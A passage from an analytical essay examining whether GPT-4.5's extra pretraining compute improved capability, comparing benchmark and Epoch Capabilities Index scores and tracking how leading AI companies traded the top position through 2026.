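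OpenAI's other remarks about scale are ambiguous. In the system card, a safety report released with the model, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x". If this means each operation was ten times as productive, effective compute rose nearly 200-fold, and a score of 50% would rise to about 74% on a rising curve. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, suggested a smaller increase. According to The Decoder, he placed the model at the next order of magnitude and said it performed as OpenAI would project from more compute and better efficiency.

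OpenAI's published comparison table gives scores for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason at length before answering. It leaves out the original GPT-4.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% | 0.99 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 0.77 |
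| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 1.73 |
| MMMLU (academic questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% | 0.26 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 74.4% | not given | 0.26 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% | 0.47 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | 0.32 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all seven tests, with a median gain of 0.47. The slope that Mertens and colleagues found for large models predicts a gain of 0.46 for a tenfold difference in compute. The match is this close partly by luck, because the slope comes from a different test and the gains range from 0.26 to 1.73. Adding PersonQA, a test of facts about people on which GPT-4.5 scored 78% and GPT-4o scored 28%, would raise the median to 0.62. OpenAI also chose the tests, and better post-training probably accounts for some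 of the improvement. Even so, if capability had stopped rising at GPT-4o's level, the gains would have been scattered around zero.

### Whether the gains were large enough

Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* described the improvements from the added parameters as hard to see, apart from huge gains on factual tests like SimpleQA. The system card said that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

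In online discussions of his essays on AI and compute, the philosopher Toby Ord claimed that each tenfold increase in compute now brings smaller practical benefits, though he accepts that the scaling laws may still hold exactly. He argued that GPT-4 improved so much on GPT-3.5 that researchers needed new benchmarks, whereas GPT-4.5 improved by about half the range of one benchmark. OpenAI barely announced GPT-4.5 and soon withdrew it.

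Ord imagined a developer training a model on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. The model's loss would keep falling as it got better at predicting its training text, but more nursery rhymes would not make it more capable at anything else. He suspects that something similar happened after GPT-4, because developers had already used most books and had mainly lower-quality text, such as Reddit comments, left to add. This is an objection to the fourth premise of the argument for parity.

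One commenter replied that nobody had pointed to an objective measure on which GPT-4.5 fell below the trend, and that it scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench. But if GPT-4 scored about 4%, roughly four-fifths of that gain came before GPT-4.5, because GPT-4o had already reached 30.7% with perhaps twice GPT-4's compute. Ord answered that benchmarks are a poor way to settle the question because they go from impossibly hard to nearly solved within a few years, but he agreed that the evidence was subjective.

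The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's position on the index to its expected score. The scale has no maximum and is set arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It is meant to be linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

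An earlier edition of Epoch AI's index includes some models from before 2023, so we can compare the previous scale-up. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback, scored 104.6. GPT-4 scored 125.8 with about 68 times the compute, a gain of 11.6 points per tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4.5 scored 137.2, a gain of 9.0 points per tenfold increase over GPT-4, or about 7.5 over GPT-4o.

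These figures are consistent with either view. The return may have fallen by about a quarter, as Ord would expect, but InstructGPT's score is very uncertain, with an interval from 80 to 112. Methods also improved between each pair of models, and we can't tell by how much. The index doesn't support the stronger claim that ten times the compute brought almost no improvement.

In March 2025, a month after GPT-4.5's release, DeepSeek nearly matched it with an update to DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with less than a hundredth of GPT-4.5's estimated compute. In Epoch AI's newer figures, the update scored 137.1 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. The original DeepSeek-V3, released three months earlier, had scored 133.0, so further work added four points with little extra training compute. OpenAI's own GPT-4.1, released in April, scored 137.5, though OpenAI has not said how much compute it used.

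### Size without reasoning training

GPT-4.5 looked worst in comparisons with reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 was probably smaller, but unlike GPT-4.5, it had reasoning training and used more compute on each answer. To measure the effect of size alone, we would need a smaller and a larger model, each with and without reasoning training. OpenAI released all of these except the larger model with reasoning training, if Epoch AI is right to guess that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

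| | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Size of GPT-4o | GPT-4o: 129.3 | o1: 142.7 |
| Size of GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.5: 137.6 | None released |

Reasoning training and longer answers added 13 points, and larger size added eight. So o1 could beat GPT-4.5 even though extra pretraining helped a lot. If the two gains were additive, a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 would have scored about 151, slightly above GPT-5, which came out that August.

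The gains from scale and reasoning training may not add, however. xAI's Grok 4 is the closest real example of a very large model with reasoning training. Epoch AI speculatively estimates its compute at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it scored 147.1, the same as OpenAI's o3 and below GPT-5. This may reflect xAI's methods more than scale.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov describes two experiments suggesting that reasoning training mostly brings out what a pretrained model already has, rather than creating new abilities. In one, researchers used only 1,000 worked examples to bring ordinary models to about the level of models trained with reinforcement learning. In the other, researchers gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt worked. Models with reasoning training did better with few attempts, but the pretrained models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts.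 Reasoning training seemed to make the models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve.

If that holds generally, reasoning training can draw more ability from a larger pretrained model, and GPT-4.5's scores understate the value of its size. Nesov cautions that much more reinforcement learning might still create new abilities, as it did for AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system.

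Ord asked why OpenAI did not then turn GPT-4.5 into a reasoning model. If it would have been too slow or expensive for users, he argued, that is a serious drawback of scaling. OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 was too expensive to replace GPT-4o, and that it was considering whether to keep offering the model to developers long term. But high running costs are a different problem from a limit on capability, because cheaper or better chips can solve them.

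### Larger models after GPT-4.5

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, about a sixth of its estimate for GPT-4.5 and three times its estimate for GPT-4, but labels the figure speculative. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the index.

Transformer's article attributes this change of direction to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways to improve models. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what GPT-5 would have needed to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, would take at least 200,000 of them. He thought it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to tie up around half the company's chips for three months when it also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining wasn't dead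 but was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

Nesov thinks GPT-4.5 was the wrong model to judge scaling by because it had too little reinforcement learning. He considers Grok 4 and GPT-5 too small to count. In his view, the first models that were notably larger than GPT-4 and got the full benefit of modern training appeared only in late 2025, and were likely Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He guesses that they used 10 to 25 times GPT-4's pretraining compute, with reinforcement learning on a comparable scale. He attributes the delay partly to hardware, since companies needed newer systems to run models of several trillion parameters for large numbers of users.

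This is an outsider's inference. Google and Anthropic have not published the size of either model, and Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for them. If Nesov is right, the advantage of size looks modest. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4 in November 2025, 3.6 points more than GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released five days earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.6, no better than GPT-5.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 153.8 in December. Nesov did not say how large GPT-5.2 was, so OpenAI may have caught up by using more compute or by using it better.

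Researchers at Epoch AI had expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. When the model came out in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credited years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. This suggests that OpenAI had gone back to spending heavily on pretraining, but the company did not say how much it spent or how much each kind of work contributed.

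### Companies that rose together

Whatever the cause, the best scores rose far above GPT-4's. The table lists some of the models that led the index. GPT-6 Astra's score comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page about that model.

| Model | Released | Index score | Epoch AI's compute estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ (speculative) |
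| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | none in the index data |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.4 | none in the index data |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | none in the index data |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | OpenAI has disclosed no figure |

GPT-6 Astra scores 41 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that a model could complete with a 50% success rate, as measured by the testing organisation METR. At that rate, 41 points would be about eight doublings.

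The lead also changed often after GPT-4, which stayed on top for 352 days until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 leading models, which led for a median of about seven weeks. By Epoch AI's dates and scores, the lead passed from one company to another about eight times, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, but that count includes the many times OpenAI replaced its own model at the top.

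Some of these changes were too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change, even one well within the margin of error, and it refits the index as new results arrive. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 points to 160. In Epoch AI's later figures, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, 161.3 to 161.0.

Short leads also partly reflect release dates. Between June 2024 and April 2026 the top score rose by about 17 points a year, or more than two points every seven weeks, so two equally capable companies could take turns leading just by releasing models at different times. Scores from February 2026 are better evidence of parity, because three companies released models within two weeks of each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 155.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 155.1.

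In August 2024, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were within about four points of one another. By June 2026, the gap between first and last had grown to 12 points. OpenAI and Anthropic were level at the top, Google and Meta were six or seven points behind, and xAI was last at 148.9, though even the trailing companies had passed GPT-4 by more than 20 points. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that no Chinese model has ever led the index.

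Rivals caught up with GPT-4, and the leading companies later tied again at much higher scores, so the first tie did not mark a fixed limit on what models could do. Matched inputs explain both ties well, as long as the inputs include reasoning training and other methods that companies can copy from one another.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute per answer

Extra pretraining did not necessarily cause the rise in scores. Top scores on the index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, and Epoch AI links this acceleration to the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7, which is 24 points above GPT-4. It used an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of GPT-4's compute. Companies could therefore have passed GPT-4 without using more pretraining compute than it did, although DeepSeek may have benefited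 from methods or outputs that richer companies paid for.

An analyst can't separate these causes if they all grow at once. Suppose a model's capability depends on three kinds of compute:

S = a + b·c + d·r + e·i

where *c*, *r* and *i* are the logarithms of the compute used for pretraining, for reinforcement learning and for each answer. If companies increase all three together, so that *r* rises by *m* and *i* by *n* whenever *c* rises by 1, scores will rise by b + dm + en for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The data reveal only this sum. It could be large even if *b*, the return on pretraining, were zero.

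Spending more compute on each answer can raise a model's score by itself. OpenAI's Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which do this, scored one to three points higher on the index than the standard versions, a larger gap than the one between many rival models.

Models with equal scores can also differ in cost. GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to compute.

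Better data on pretraining would help, but outsiders no longer have it for the leading models. Epoch AI publishes compute estimates for 2026 open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia, all below 10²⁵ FLOP. It gives none for that year's leading closed models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last leading closed model with an estimate is GPT-5, and that estimate is speculative.

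GPT-4.5 is therefore still the best evidence on whether more pretraining alone keeps improving capability, because it had much more pretraining compute than GPT-4o and no reasoning training. Its results suggest that about ten times GPT-4o's compute brings a real but moderate gain. It is unknown whether the gains continue much beyond that scale. In late 2025, Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, less than three times his organisation's estimate for GPT-4.5, until 2027.
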